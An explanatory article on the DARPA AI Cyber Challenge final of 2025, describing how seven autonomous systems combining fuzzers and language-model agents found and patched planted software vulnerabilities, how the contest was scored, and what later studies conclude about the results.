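# The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge final of 2025: how AI systems found and patched software vulnerabilities, and what the results show

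## The task set for the finalists and how it was scored

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from August 2023 to August 2025. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won it. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems in the final worked without human help and together found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in copies of real programs, and patched 43. The article originally gave the number planted as 70, which DARPA later corrected to 63.

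A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its developers never intended, such as leak data or run the outsider's own code. A patch is a change to the source code that removes the flaw. Anyone may read and reuse open-source code, so its flaws spread widely as the same components are built into many products. When it launched the challenge, DARPA (2023) cited a Linux Foundation estimate that open-source code is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, from phones to electrical grids. Volunteers maintain much of this code, and flaws in it can remain for years. Heartbleed, a bug in a common encryption library, went unnoticed for nearly two and a half years before a fix circulated in spring 2014. By then it had exposed an estimated half a million secure servers.

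The Heartbleed figures come from DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), which announced the preliminary result of the agency's first attempt to automate this work. As in 2025, the entrants were cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find, prove and patch software vulnerabilities without human help. More than 100 teams entered the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, and seven reached its final in Las Vegas. There, their machines played capture the flag, defending their own software while probing their opponents' for weaknesses. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours. A system named Mayhem won the $2 million first prize. Shellphish, which was also a finalist in 2025, came third.

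The machines in the 2016 contest worked on compiled programs that DARPA had commissioned for it, running on a purpose-built operating system. The AI Cyber Challenge used the source code of real projects, gave every team access to large language models, and dropped the attacks on opponents' machines. Its results are therefore evidence of how well such systems find and repair flaws, but they don't directly measure how well the systems write working attacks.

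### From the launch to the final

DARPA opened the contest on 9 August 2023 with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners, and ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, joined later. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023) lists almost $20 million in prizes, and the total later grew to $29.5 million. Small businesses received $7 million in the opening phase, the seven finalists received $2 million each, and the top three teams in the final received a further $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Teams had to agree to release their systems as open source to collect their prizes.

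The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by members of three finalist teams and the contest's organisers, reports 42 competing teams, while DARPA (2024) says it tested nearly 40 systems. All the systems worked on the same five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite, the automation server Jenkins and the document parser Apache Tika. They found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, eleven in C code and four in Java. One system also found a real bug in SQLite. DARPA later reported that the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%, which implies a total of about 60.

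The systems patched about two thirds of the flaws they found, but missed most of the flaws present. The rules contributed to the low patch count. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had already proved, so a system that was good at patching but poor at finding flaws could submit few patches.

### What the systems received

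In the final, the organisers sent each system a stream of challenges. Each challenge included a project's source code, tools for building it and a deadline. Every scored challenge also included at least one harness, a small program that feeds test inputs into one part of a larger program. Harnesses are used in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to see which ones break it. The organisers took the harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, a Google-backed project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Systems could also build the code with a sanitizer, a checking tool inside the program that reports errors, such as writing outside a block of memory, that might otherwise go unnoticed.

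To claim a discovery, a system had to submit a proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that repeatably makes the program crash or misbehave. Such a proof is much less than a working attack. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that lets some input cause a crash through a harness. This excluded flaws in code that no harness reached, and flaws that leaked private data with no sanitizer to turn the leak into a crash.

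Challenges came in two types. In a full scan, the system searched a whole code base. In a delta scan, it received the code and a set of changes and had to look for flaws that those changes exposed, including old ones that had previously been unreachable. During some challenges the organisers also sent a SARIF report, a warning from a code-scanning tool in a standard format, and the system had to judge whether it was valid. Five of the 13 reports were false alarms.

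After three unscored rehearsals from April onwards, the scored round opened in late June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours, during which no team could intervene in its system. Each team had $85,000 of Microsoft cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial language models, and anything submitted after a system exceeded either budget earned no points. The organisers issued 53 challenges, but five were not scored because they had no harness. The other 48 (16 full scans and 32 delta scans) came from 24 repositories, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The repositories ranged from 16,000 lines of code in the image library libexif to 4.9 million in the network analyser Wireshark.

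The 63 planted vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java, covered 34 recognised types of weakness. Wireshark had twelve and the PDF library PDFBox had nine, while seven repositories had none. In those seven, the finalists could score only on real vulnerabilities, or zero-days, which are flaws already present in the original program and unknown to its maintainers.

Language models train on public code and bug reports, so a model might recognise a published flaw from memory without analysing the code. The organisers therefore made most of the planted flaws by hand, as variations on historical bugs. A small number of the flaws counted as planted were real ones that the organisers came across while building the challenges or took from unreported OSS-Fuzz findings.

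Handmade flaws may not resemble the mistakes real programmers make. DARPA meant them to mimic real-world issues, but Zhang and colleagues describe a few as puzzle-style backdoors, labelled with a "flag" string, that a patch could delete. The delta scans were also easier than much real code review, because the sets of changes that contained a planted flaw were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, a fairly small area to search.

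### How the points worked

Each challenge had its own score, and a team's total was the sum over all challenges:

challenge score = accuracy multiplier × (proofs + patches + SARIF verdicts + bundles)

A proof had a weight of 2, a patch 6 and a correct SARIF verdict 1. A time factor then scaled each of these:

time factor = 0.5 + remaining time / (2 × total time)

An instant submission earned full value, and one at the deadline earned half. For a SARIF verdict, the clock started when the report arrived.

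| Submission | Weight | Possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 to 6 |
| SARIF verdict | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | depends on contents | −7 to +7 |

A bundle was a submission that linked a proof, a patch and a SARIF report, or any two of them, to the same vulnerability. A bundle with a proof and a patch earned half their combined value. Including a SARIF report added 1 point if the rest of the bundle was only a proof, 2 points if it was only a patch, and 3 points if it was both. One wrong link made the bundle's whole value negative.

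The accuracy multiplier was 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of a team's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. Inaccurate submissions included proofs that did not reproduce, wrong SARIF verdicts, faulty bundles, and patches that failed to build, fixed nothing or duplicated another patch. Duplicate proofs did not lower r. Patches that built but broke the project's functional tests did not lower it either, because DARPA regarded failing a test run and trying again as normal software development.

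For example, suppose a system submits a proof one hour into a delta scan, which had a six-hour window (a full scan had twelve). With five hours left, the time factor is 0.5 + 5/12 = 0.917, and the proof earns 1.83 points. A patch submitted after two hours has a time factor of 0.833 and earns 5.00 points. Correctly bundling the two adds half of their combined 6.83 points, or 3.42. If the system makes no errors, the multiplier is 1 and it scores 10.25 points for the challenge.

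If the same system had also submitted three inaccurate patches, three of its six submissions would have been accurate. That makes r = 0.5 and the multiplier 1 − 0.5^4 = 0.9375, so the total would have dropped by 0.64 points to 9.61. With twelve inaccurate patches, r would have been 0.2, and the total would have dropped by more than four points to 6.05.

### What the rules rewarded

Patches earned the most points, and they earned more when a system identified which proof each patch belonged to. In the example, the proof alone accounts for 1.83 of the 10.25 points. Speed mattered less than producing a patch, since even a last-minute patch earned more (3 points) than an instant proof (2 points).

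A moderate amount of guessing could also raise a system's score. If the system in the example adds one speculative patch just before the deadline, a wrong guess loses about 0.04 points and a right one gains 3, so guessing raises the expected score if the patch has more than about a 1.3% chance of being right. After three wrong patches, the next guess needs about a 12% chance. If a system had no points on a challenge, the multiplier had nothing to reduce there. However, a speculative patch scored only if it fixed a flaw that some team or the organisers had proved.

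Teams responded to these incentives differently. Trail of Bits, a New York security company that finished second, used interviews from just before the results came out to compare the finalists' approaches in *AIxCC finals* (2025). It reports that Theori, which finished third, allowed itself up to two speculative patches for every patch backed by a proof. Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta never submitted a patch without a proof, and Team Atlanta switched off its system's ability to do so before the final.

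Teams could submit speculative patches only because DARPA had dropped the semifinal rule that tied each patch to the team's own proof. The final tested the patch itself more strictly. The organisers pooled the proofs from all seven teams with their own, grouped them by underlying flaw, and credited a patch only if it stopped every crash in the pool for at least one flaw. A patch that blocked the input its author had seen but left another route to the same bug open would fail if anyone else had found that route. This gave teams a reason to attack each other's patches, and Trail of Bits built a way to pick out proofs that might break them.

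The pooled test still checked patches only against known crashes, so it could miss a semantically incorrect patch, one that passes the automatic tests but leaves the cause in place or changes the program's intended behavior. The guide provided for further review of patches after the round and banned crude tricks such as stopping a memory error by deleting every call that frees memory.

The other large change was in how the systems were run. In the semifinal, the organisers ran each system on a fixed cluster of three machines without internet access, and teams could use only approved commercial models. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) gives the limits as four hours and $100 of model use per challenge. In the final, teams deployed their systems on their own cloud accounts, could train custom models, and had model credits averaging more than $900 per challenge.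 They also took on the risk that a system might crash on the second day, with nobody allowed to restart it.

DARPA compares the 37% of planted flaws found in the semifinal with the 86% found in the final to show how far the technology advanced in a year. Some of that rise must be real progress, but the two rounds differed in software, time limits, budgets and rules, so the figures don't show how much of it came from better systems and how much from easier conditions.

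## How the seven systems found flaws and wrote patches

All seven finalists combined conventional bug-finding tools with commercial language models, but they differed widely in how much of the work they left to the models. The systems were Atlantis (Team Atlanta), Buttercup (Trail of Bits), RoboDuck (Theori), FuzzingBrain (All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain), Artiphishell (Shellphish), BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) and Lacrosse (a team of the same name). Members of Team Atlanta led a study by Zhang and colleagues, who read the code each team submitted and relied on the code where it disagreed with the team's own account. Three of the seven teams confirmed the resulting descriptions.

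### A flaw that random inputs rarely reach

One of the planted flaws was in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library that reads and writes archive files such as ZIPs. An archive stores a name for each file inside it, and the program that unpacks the archive uses that name as the path to write to. In a name such as `../../settings`, each `../` means "go up one folder", so a program that doesn't check the name would write outside the folder the user chose. Security engineers call this path traversal, and the usual defence is to clean up and check every path before using it.

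URL encoding, the scheme web addresses use for special characters, can turn `../` into `%2e%2e%2f`. The altered code in Commons Compress checked a path before decoding it, so an encoded path passed the check and decoding then restored the `../`. The flaw was in a delta scan whose changes covered 166 lines in ten files.

Every system ran many fuzzers in parallel. Modern fuzzers start from sample inputs, called seeds, vary them, and record which parts of the code each variation reaches. They keep the variations that reach new code and vary those in turn, so they gradually reach deeper into the program.

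This feedback does little to help a fuzzer find the Commons Compress flaw. The fuzzer would have to produce several three-character codes in the right order, and an almost correct string generally reaches no more code than a wrong one. Systems in the contest triggered the flaw, but conventional fuzzers did not when Zhang and colleagues later ran them on the planted flaws, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours in each of three runs.

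### How language models helped the fuzzers

Before a fuzzer starts, a language model can read the harness, work out what input format it expects, and supply seeds in that format. If the fuzzer later stops reaching new code, the model can read the condition blocking it and produce an input that satisfies that condition. Six systems used models to generate seeds, and in all six the model wrote a Python script that produced the inputs instead of writing them directly.

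Scripts suit the task because a program can calculate lengths and encodings exactly. In *ATLANTIS*, the technical report on the winning system, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) describe byte-level processing as a weak point of language models. Their team wrote a library that packs values into the byte layout a harness requires and reports an error if the model's script specifies something impossible. For Commons Compress, a script can build an otherwise valid input and insert an encoded path in the right place.

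Five teams also brought seeds they had collected from public fuzzing databases before the contest. Only Atlantis added concolic execution, which records the conditions an input met on its way through the program and uses a mathematical solver to find inputs that would take a different branch.

### Going straight for the suspicious code

Five systems could also build a proof directly with a language model. Four of them began by listing suspicious places in the code. They combined the judgement of models with static analysers, which examine code without running it, and with lists of functions that attackers like to reach, such as those that open files or run commands. (Buttercup had no such list and left its model to decide where to look.)

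An agent (a language model that calls tools and acts on the results in a loop) then tried to write an input that would trigger the flaw. Depending on the system, the agent could look up which functions call which, see what code an attempt had reached, or step through the program in a debugger. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell split this job between one agent that got the program to reach the suspicious function and another that worked out what would make it fail there.

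In a delta scan, the agent can start from the changed lines. For the Commons Compress flaw, it has to trace data from the harness to the function that opens a file, recognise that decoding comes after the check, and produce an input with an encoded path. A Java program doesn't crash just because it opens the wrong file, so the proof also requires an error from the sanitizer in Jazzer, the Java fuzzer that OSS-Fuzz uses.

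All five systems with a proof-writing agent passed that agent's inputs to their fuzzers. They included inputs that had failed to trigger a flaw, because an input that reaches the right function with slightly wrong contents may need only a small random change to work. In Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell, the fuzzers also sent the agents data on which code they had reached, along with inputs that had reached a suspicious function without triggering a flaw.

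All seven systems submitted each unique proof as soon as they had it. Before submitting, Atlantis reran each proof in a copy of the organisers' environment. In delta scans, it also checked that the same input did not crash the older version of the code, because flaws that could already be triggered there earned nothing.

### From a proof to a patch

All seven systems used roughly the same repair loop. They looked for the cause of the flaw, wrote a patch, rebuilt the program, and reran the proof of vulnerability and usually the project's own tests. If something failed, the model tried again with the error messages. The systems checked passing patches for duplicates before submitting them.

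The cause of a crash can be harder to find than the crash itself. In Commons Compress, the sanitizer reports a file access, but the mistake is the order of two earlier steps. Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell had separate components to diagnose the cause before any model wrote a patch. All seven systems gave the patch-writing model the crash report and a way to search the code, and four also let it inspect the running program.

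The correct repair decodes the path before checking it, so that the code checks the path it will actually use. Zhang and colleagues class this as a textbook fix. Producing the proof was the hard part.

Rerunning the proof eliminates patches that fail to block it, and the project's tests, which BugBuster skipped, eliminate many that break normal behaviour. But a patch that rejected only the exact string `%2e%2e%2f` could pass both checks and still let through `..%2f`, which decodes to the same path. The more proofs a system had for a flaw, the more likely it was to catch such a patch. Buttercup tested against up to 15 proofs for each sanitizer, while Atlantis wrote each patch against one proof and then checked it against all of them. Artiphishell also fuzzed the patched program for five minutes to look for ways around the fix, and three systems also used a language model to assess patches.

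Each attempt at a patch required a new build, which limited how many attempts a team could make. Team Atlanta reports in its post on the final that validating one patch for the web server Nginx took more than ten minutes. The team reused compiled files between attempts to reduce that time.

A fuzzer may produce dozens of crashing inputs for one flaw, sometimes with crashes in different places, and a second patch for the same flaw counted as inaccurate. Atlantis tested each new crashing input against its existing patches. If a patch stopped the crash, the system treated the input as another symptom of the same flaw and wrote no new patch. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the patching part of Atlantis, explains that the system repeated the check after writing a patch, in case another patch had fixed the flaw in the meantime.

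This sorting depends on what counts as one flaw. The organisers planted several nearly identical errors in one function of the network tool shadowsocks-libev, including three in the code that reads the words `true`, `false` and `null`, one for each word. Atlantis had a proof only for the `true` error, but its patch corrected the length check for all three words. The organisers counted these as three vulnerabilities, though a maintainer might reasonably call them one bug.

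### When to submit, and whether to patch without a proof

The time factor favoured submitting a patch immediately, but waiting let a system collect more proofs and pick a patch that stopped them all. Atlantis and Buttercup submitted as soon as a patch passed their checks. Once an hour, BugBuster worked out a small set of patches that covered all its proofs. Artiphishell waited at least an hour, then submitted the patches that stopped the most proofs.

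Delaying a patch by an hour in a six-hour delta scan reduced its value by half a point out of six, slightly less than was lost to the three inaccurate patches in the earlier scoring example. So neither policy had a large advantage for a system that made few mistakes.

RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse also wrote patches for suspected flaws that they had not triggered. This makes sense when a flaw is easy to recognise but hard to reach. If a system noticed the misplaced decoding step in Commons Compress but couldn't build an input to exploit it, it could still fix the order and earn the points for a patch.

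The risk is that the repair loop loses its most useful test. With no proof to rerun, a patch for an imaginary flaw can pass the build and the project's tests as easily as a patch for a real one. All three teams limited the number of these patches and held them back in case a proof turned up:

- RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes, and submitted them only if its patches with proofs had been succeeding.
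- FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had gone, when a patch was worth 4.5 points.
- Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline, when a patch was worth little more than 3.

Team Atlanta debated this option at length and tested it on its internal benchmark before switching it off. The team credits Theori with three correct patches made without proofs and wants to explore the method further.

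Teams made a similar choice about SARIF reports. Atlantis and Buttercup endorsed a report only if it matched one of their proofs, and otherwise gave no verdict. Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse relied mainly on a language model to assess reports, which let them reject false alarms but risked more wrong answers. FuzzingBrain looked for a matching proof first and used a model if it found none, but never submitted a rejection.

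### Atlantis: many independent parts

The seven designs put these pieces together in different ways:

| System | Models generate seeds | Models list suspicious code | Models build proofs | Patches without a proof | Patch writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Eight agents |
| Buttercup | Yes | No | Yes | No | Four agents in sequence |
| RoboDuck | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One agent that consults others |
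| FuzzingBrain | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | One design, many strategies |
| Artiphishell | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Two contrasting patchers |
| BugBuster | Yes | No | No | No | One agent, 16 configurations |
| Lacrosse | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | One workflow, several models |

Team Atlanta worried most that a small bug could disable its system, Atlantis, when nobody was allowed to touch it. Hours before the final deadline, the team found such a bug. Atlantis skipped files with "fuzz" in their path to avoid patching harnesses, but the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names during testing. With names like that, Atlantis would have skipped everything. The team fixed the rule, although the project names in the scored round did not contain the word.

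Atlantis combined several systems so that one could fail without stopping the others. It had separate bug finders for C and Java, and a third, called Multilang, that handled both. Separate groups developed them, shared little with each other, and deliberately made opposite choices. The C system inserted a lot of measuring code when it compiled a program and used language models sparingly. Multilang relied more on language models and avoided changes to the build, which can break on an unfamiliar project. The Java system concentrated on security-sensitive functions, because most Java vulnerabilities involve a call to one of them.

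Multilang had six ways of generating inputs. Two of them used no language model during the contest, so Multilang could keep working if the model budget ran out or a provider went down. A language model also listed suspicious code for the fuzzer to target. Because this list could be wrong, Multilang chose only half its seeds by how much of the relevant code they reached. It chose a quarter at random from the seeds that reached any of that code, and a quarter at random from all seeds.

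The team also spent a lot of effort on older tools. When it tested SymCC, a program for concolic execution, on 411 OSS-Fuzz projects in C and C++, SymCC failed to compile 161 of them. After the team repaired it, it failed on two. According to the team's incomplete logs, the supplied seeds and ordinary fuzzing accounted for 56.8% of Atlantis's verified proofs. The figure counts only the component that produced the final input, so it leaves out any help that models gave earlier.

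Team Atlanta used several agents to write patches. Zhang and colleagues count eight, including the open-source coding agents Aider and SWE-agent, though Team Atlanta counts six in its own post. The agents approached repairs differently. For instance, Vincent first worked out what the code was supposed to guarantee, while Prism cycled between analysis, patching and evaluation. One agent used a custom model, fine-tuned from Meta's Llama, to choose which parts of the code to read. No other finalist used a fine-tuned model in the final.

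Atlantis accepted the first patch that passed its checks. Comparing several candidates might have produced better patches, but it would have taken longer and left the system waiting on agents that had crashed. The fastest agents tended to write the worst patches, such as ones that just deleted the faulty function, so the team grouped the agents on four machines and had each machine try its more reliable agents first. It also spread the agents across model providers so that one company's usage limits wouldn't stall them all.

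Using so many agents may not have made the patches much better. Kim and colleagues later gave five of the team's agents five attempts each at 92 contest flaws, counting a patch as successful if it stopped the proof from triggering the flaw and passed the tests. The two best agents each repaired 84, and all five together repaired 87. Reliability is a stronger reason to use several agents. During the final, one agent failed because a code-navigation tool did not start, but the others kept working. However, all of them depended on a single coordinator. A broken file link in the system software systemd stopped the coordinator from starting, so Atlantis could not patch three flaws for which it had proofs.

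### Buttercup and RoboDuck

Trail of Bits gave its models much less freedom. Its engineers divided the task into fixed steps in advance and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. Its system, Buttercup, ran standard fuzzers and used models to write seeds, the inputs that fuzzers start from. An agent also wrote proofs of vulnerability, using advice about the type of weakness involved.

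Its four patching agents worked in sequence. One diagnosed the cause, one chose a strategy for the fix and one wrote the code. The fourth examined failures at any stage and suggested what to change. The team believed that mid-tier models would be good enough if each had a small, well-defined job, so it used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini and avoided the more expensive reasoning models. It still fed its models about three times as much text as Atlantis did.

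It is unclear whether stronger models would have helped. Kim and colleagues suggest in the Atlantis report that using more powerful models may have contributed to their win, but the same team wrote in a post that the small GPT-4o-mini often beat larger models on its tasks. Nobody has run the systems with their models swapped, and the two designs differ in too many other ways for the contest result to show how much the models mattered.

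Theori's system, RoboDuck, went furthest in letting agents direct the work. It kept a list of possible bugs and organised everything else around it. Models and the static analyser Infer added candidates, and other agents filtered them, tried to prove they were real and wrote patches. RoboDuck also checked incoming SARIF reports against the list and rejected those without a match, but it could change the verdict when new evidence appeared.

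A search like this produces many false candidates, so filtering them has to use little computation. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next. RoboDuck used those probabilities as a measure of confidence, which takes far less computation than asking for a written argument about every candidate. The agent that wrote patches could call a separate agent to answer questions about the source code.

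Keeping one list made it easier to connect related findings. If RoboDuck patched a suspected flaw and later found a proof for it, it could bundle the patch with the proof. But a single mistaken candidate could lead to both an unnecessary patch and a wrong verdict on a SARIF report.

### The other four systems

FuzzingBrain came from one of the smallest teams, which had AI write more than 90% of its code. The team kept the architecture simple and used 23 strategies, each in a separate Python script, to vary the instructions it gave the models. FuzzingBrain's fuzzers were basic and, unlike the other teams', did not share what they found with one another.

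Shellphish tried to cover nearly every known technique. Its system, Artiphishell, had 53 components, which a custom platform started when needed. One component used a language model to add hints to the program about which internal states the fuzzer should explore. For repairs, Artiphishell used both an agent that chose its own steps and a simpler patcher that relied on conventional program analysis and used a model to generate a fix in one step.

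BugBuster was mainly a conventional fuzzing system. Language models helped it find bugs, chiefly by writing seeds. Its team preferred simple, stable tools, and it simplified academic techniques before using them. Language models also wrote the patches, through a single agent that tried 16 combinations of randomness settings and background information.

Lacrosse used a task distributor written in the programming language Lisp to coordinate fuzzing, analysis and patching. Several language models voted on which pieces of code looked suspicious. The system had no agent to prove that this code contained flaws, so it sent the suspected flaws directly to patching, where it tried cheaper models first and moved to more expensive ones if those failed.

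## What the systems found, patched and missed

The seven finalists found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, or 86% and 68% of the corrected total of 63. Andrew Carney, the contest's manager, used the earlier total of 70 at the award ceremony in August 2025 (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*), so his percentages were 77% and 61%. Some research from 2026 still uses those figures.

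Both rates combine the results of all seven teams, so a flaw counts as found if any one system found it. Trail of Bits' system found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19 (Trail of Bits, 2025). Even if all 28 were planted, that is less than half of the planted flaws.

The 68% is the share of all planted flaws that the teams patched, although DARPA also loosely describes it as the share of "the vulnerabilities identified." The teams patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found. In the semifinal, they patched 68% of the flaws they found (15 of 22), so the systems improved much more at finding flaws than at repairing those they found.

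Some of that improvement may come from easier flaws, in addition to the final's longer deadlines, bigger budgets and looser rules. Zhang and colleagues triggered 54% of the final's planted flaws with ordinary fuzzers alone, compared with the 37% that complete systems had found in the semifinal.

### Why Atlantis won

| System | Final score | Accepted proofs | Accepted patches | Points lost to inaccuracy |
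|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 0.4 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 0.6 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 16.3 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 13.5 |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 0.1 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

The numbers of accepted proofs and patches are calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and may include some for real vulnerabilities. BugBuster had almost as many accepted proofs as the winner but finished sixth.

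The study attributes most of the gap in scores to stability. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, and Atlantis earned points in all of them. Buttercup stalled after the third phase and RoboDuck after the fourth. The most likely cause is Wireshark, which was introduced in the third phase and needed about 1 TB of disk space for its build files. One build takes 20.9 GB, so a system that kept a separate copy for each of the 47 harnesses would need roughly that much. RoboDuck also seems to have kept working on first-phase challenges long after they closed. These explanations are informed guesses, because the teams sent the organisers only part of their logs.

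Other systems also failed for mundane reasons. After Lacrosse submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, its central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. BugBuster lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. Shellphish set Artiphishell's language-model budget incorrectly. Atlantis failed silently on every challenge from Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files.

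Theori lost second place because of penalties for inaccuracy. Its system, RoboDuck, had 227.0 points before penalties to Buttercup's 220.0, but a 16.3-point penalty left it 8.7 points behind. The difference in prize money was $1.5 million. Only 20 of RoboDuck's 63 counted patches were accurate. Team Atlanta initially presented this as a result of patching without proofs. The later study found that the bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, and suggests that the system generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

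The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which design finds or repairs flaws best. A system that runs for six days without help must be reliable, but a full disk is poor evidence of how well its methods work.

### How many flaws ordinary fuzzing could trigger

To separate ability from reliability, Zhang and colleagues tried simpler tools on each planted flaw. To find the flaws, they ran several standard fuzzers in parallel on the harness that led to each one, with the fuzzers sharing useful inputs. The fuzzers triggered 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, or 34 of the 63 overall.

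The contest systems found about three quarters of the flaws that ordinary fuzzing could not trigger (22 of 29, with eight in C and 14 in Java). This is better evidence of what language models added than the headline 86%. Few teams had made major improvements to their fuzzers by other means, and FuzzingBrain, which had only basic fuzzers alongside its models, found several of the 22. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody has rerun the systems with their models switched off.

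Many of these flaws required an input with a precise structure, such as a PDF with an embedded form or a spreadsheet that makes the program contact another server. Random changes almost always break such a file, so it never reaches the faulty code, but a model can read the parsing code and write a valid file. The systems also found some flaws in curl where the route to the faulty code was hidden because the program chose which function to call only while running.

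Fifteen of the 22 flaws that the systems found and ordinary fuzzing had not were in delta scans, where the supplied changes narrowed the search. The other seven were in full scans, which contained 33 planted flaws. The systems' advantage over fuzzing was much clearer when they reviewed a recent change than when they searched a whole code base.

The fuzzing test's total of 34 flaws isn't directly comparable with the contest systems' results, because the test had several advantages. The researchers specified which harness to use, while a contest system working on Wireshark had to divide its effort among 47. They also dedicated processors to each flaw and counted a success in any of three runs. The test didn't have to sort duplicate crashes, write patches, or keep running for 143 hours. However, longer runs or better starting inputs might have triggered more flaws. The total shows roughly how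 many of the flaws were easy to trigger.

BugBuster, with its 41 accepted proofs, gives some idea of how a system centred on fuzzing could do under contest conditions.

### What nobody found

All seven systems missed the same nine planted flaws. The study's counts imply that ordinary fuzzing could trigger two of them but not the other seven.

Two of those seven were in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. To reach them, an input had to survive encryption or a series of bit-level calculations. Language models tend to make mistakes when they work through such steps themselves, and Zhang and colleagues suggest having them check the results with tools.

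One PDFBox harness led to six planted flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. Such failures look alike, so a system can easily mistake two flaws for one. The easiest flaw to trigger also stopped the program before it could reach some of the others. A system could have patched that flaw in its own copy and kept searching, but none tried.

Some systems missed other flaws because of small technical details. One bug in systemd appeared only when the program processed the same input a second time. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, but some systems ran theirs only once, saw no crash and discarded a valid proof. Detecting an arithmetic error in the video decoder dav1d required a different sanitizer from the usual one, and only Buttercup handled it.

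The study's counts imply that the systems found at least 36 of the 40 C flaws (90%) and at most 18 of the 23 Java flaws (78%), although DARPA reported similar success rates in the two languages.

Several systems had more trouble judging warnings from others, supplied as SARIF reports, than proving flaws they had found themselves. BugBuster gave the correct verdict on 10 of the 13 reports, and Artiphishell on nine. Atlantis endorsed a report only when it matched a proof, but still endorsed two of the five false alarms. The systems were much better at linking their own findings. Of their 99 bundles of linked findings, 91 were correct, and seven of the other eight failed because of a bad patch, although the link was correct.

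### How many patches were right

Zhang and colleagues tested patching with two comparatively simple agents, Anthropic's general coding tool Claude Code and one of the agents from Atlantis. They gave both agents the proofs, so neither had to find the flaws itself. Claude Code correctly repaired 33 of the 63 flaws and the Atlantis agent 31. Between them they repaired 36 different flaws.

The contest systems patched 16 flaws that neither agent could, but missed nine of the 36. Some of the nine probably never reached the patching stage, because no system had a proof. For others, the systems ran out of time. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each flaw, and building Wireshark took most of that. As a result, Atlantis failed to fix a flaw that one of its own agents could fix in the laboratory. As with fuzzing, the agents worked under easier conditions than a full system.

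Apache POI was difficult even under those conditions. Several teams found flaws in it, but no team repaired any of the seven the organisers planted, and the two laboratory agents repaired only three. Infinite loops and similar hangs caused trouble across the Java projects, because a program that never finishes gives little indication of where the fault lies.

The automatic checks in the laboratory test also missed many incorrect patches. Claude Code's patches for 53 flaws and the Atlantis agent's patches for 57 passed every check. After reading these patches, the researchers rejected 20 of Claude Code's (38%) and 26 of Atlantis's (46%) as semantically incorrect.

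One flawed patch was for libavif, an image library in which the organisers had planted an error that made the program read past the end of a block of memory. The patch stopped the crash and passed the tests, but it mishandled the neighbouring pixels used to convert the image to another colour format, so the edges came out in the wrong colours. Other patches capped the number of times a loop could run without fixing what made it endless, or removed a crash by introducing a memory leak.

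The study compares these error rates with the finalists' patch accuracy, which was 84% for Atlantis and 79% for Buttercup, and concludes that most of the finalists did better. Those accuracies imply error rates of 16% and 21%, but the laboratory and competition rates measure different things. A finalist's accuracy is the share of its counted submissions that earned points. Under the scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), those submissions include patches that failed to build, whereas the laboratory rates cover only patches that passed the automatic checks. Conversely, a patch that earned points could still have a defect that only a human reader would notice.

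The finalists' table is also unclear about duplicates. Its description excludes them, but the study partly attributes the low accuracy of RoboDuck (32%) and FuzzingBrain (23%) to duplicate patches. Artiphishell's 100% accuracy is based on only 11 patches.

The finalists may have written sounder patches than the simple agents, particularly since they tested them against more proofs, but the comparison doesn't show that they did. Automatic tests were also used to determine which of the 43 flaws counted as patched, so a maintainer would probably accept fewer of the fixes unchanged.

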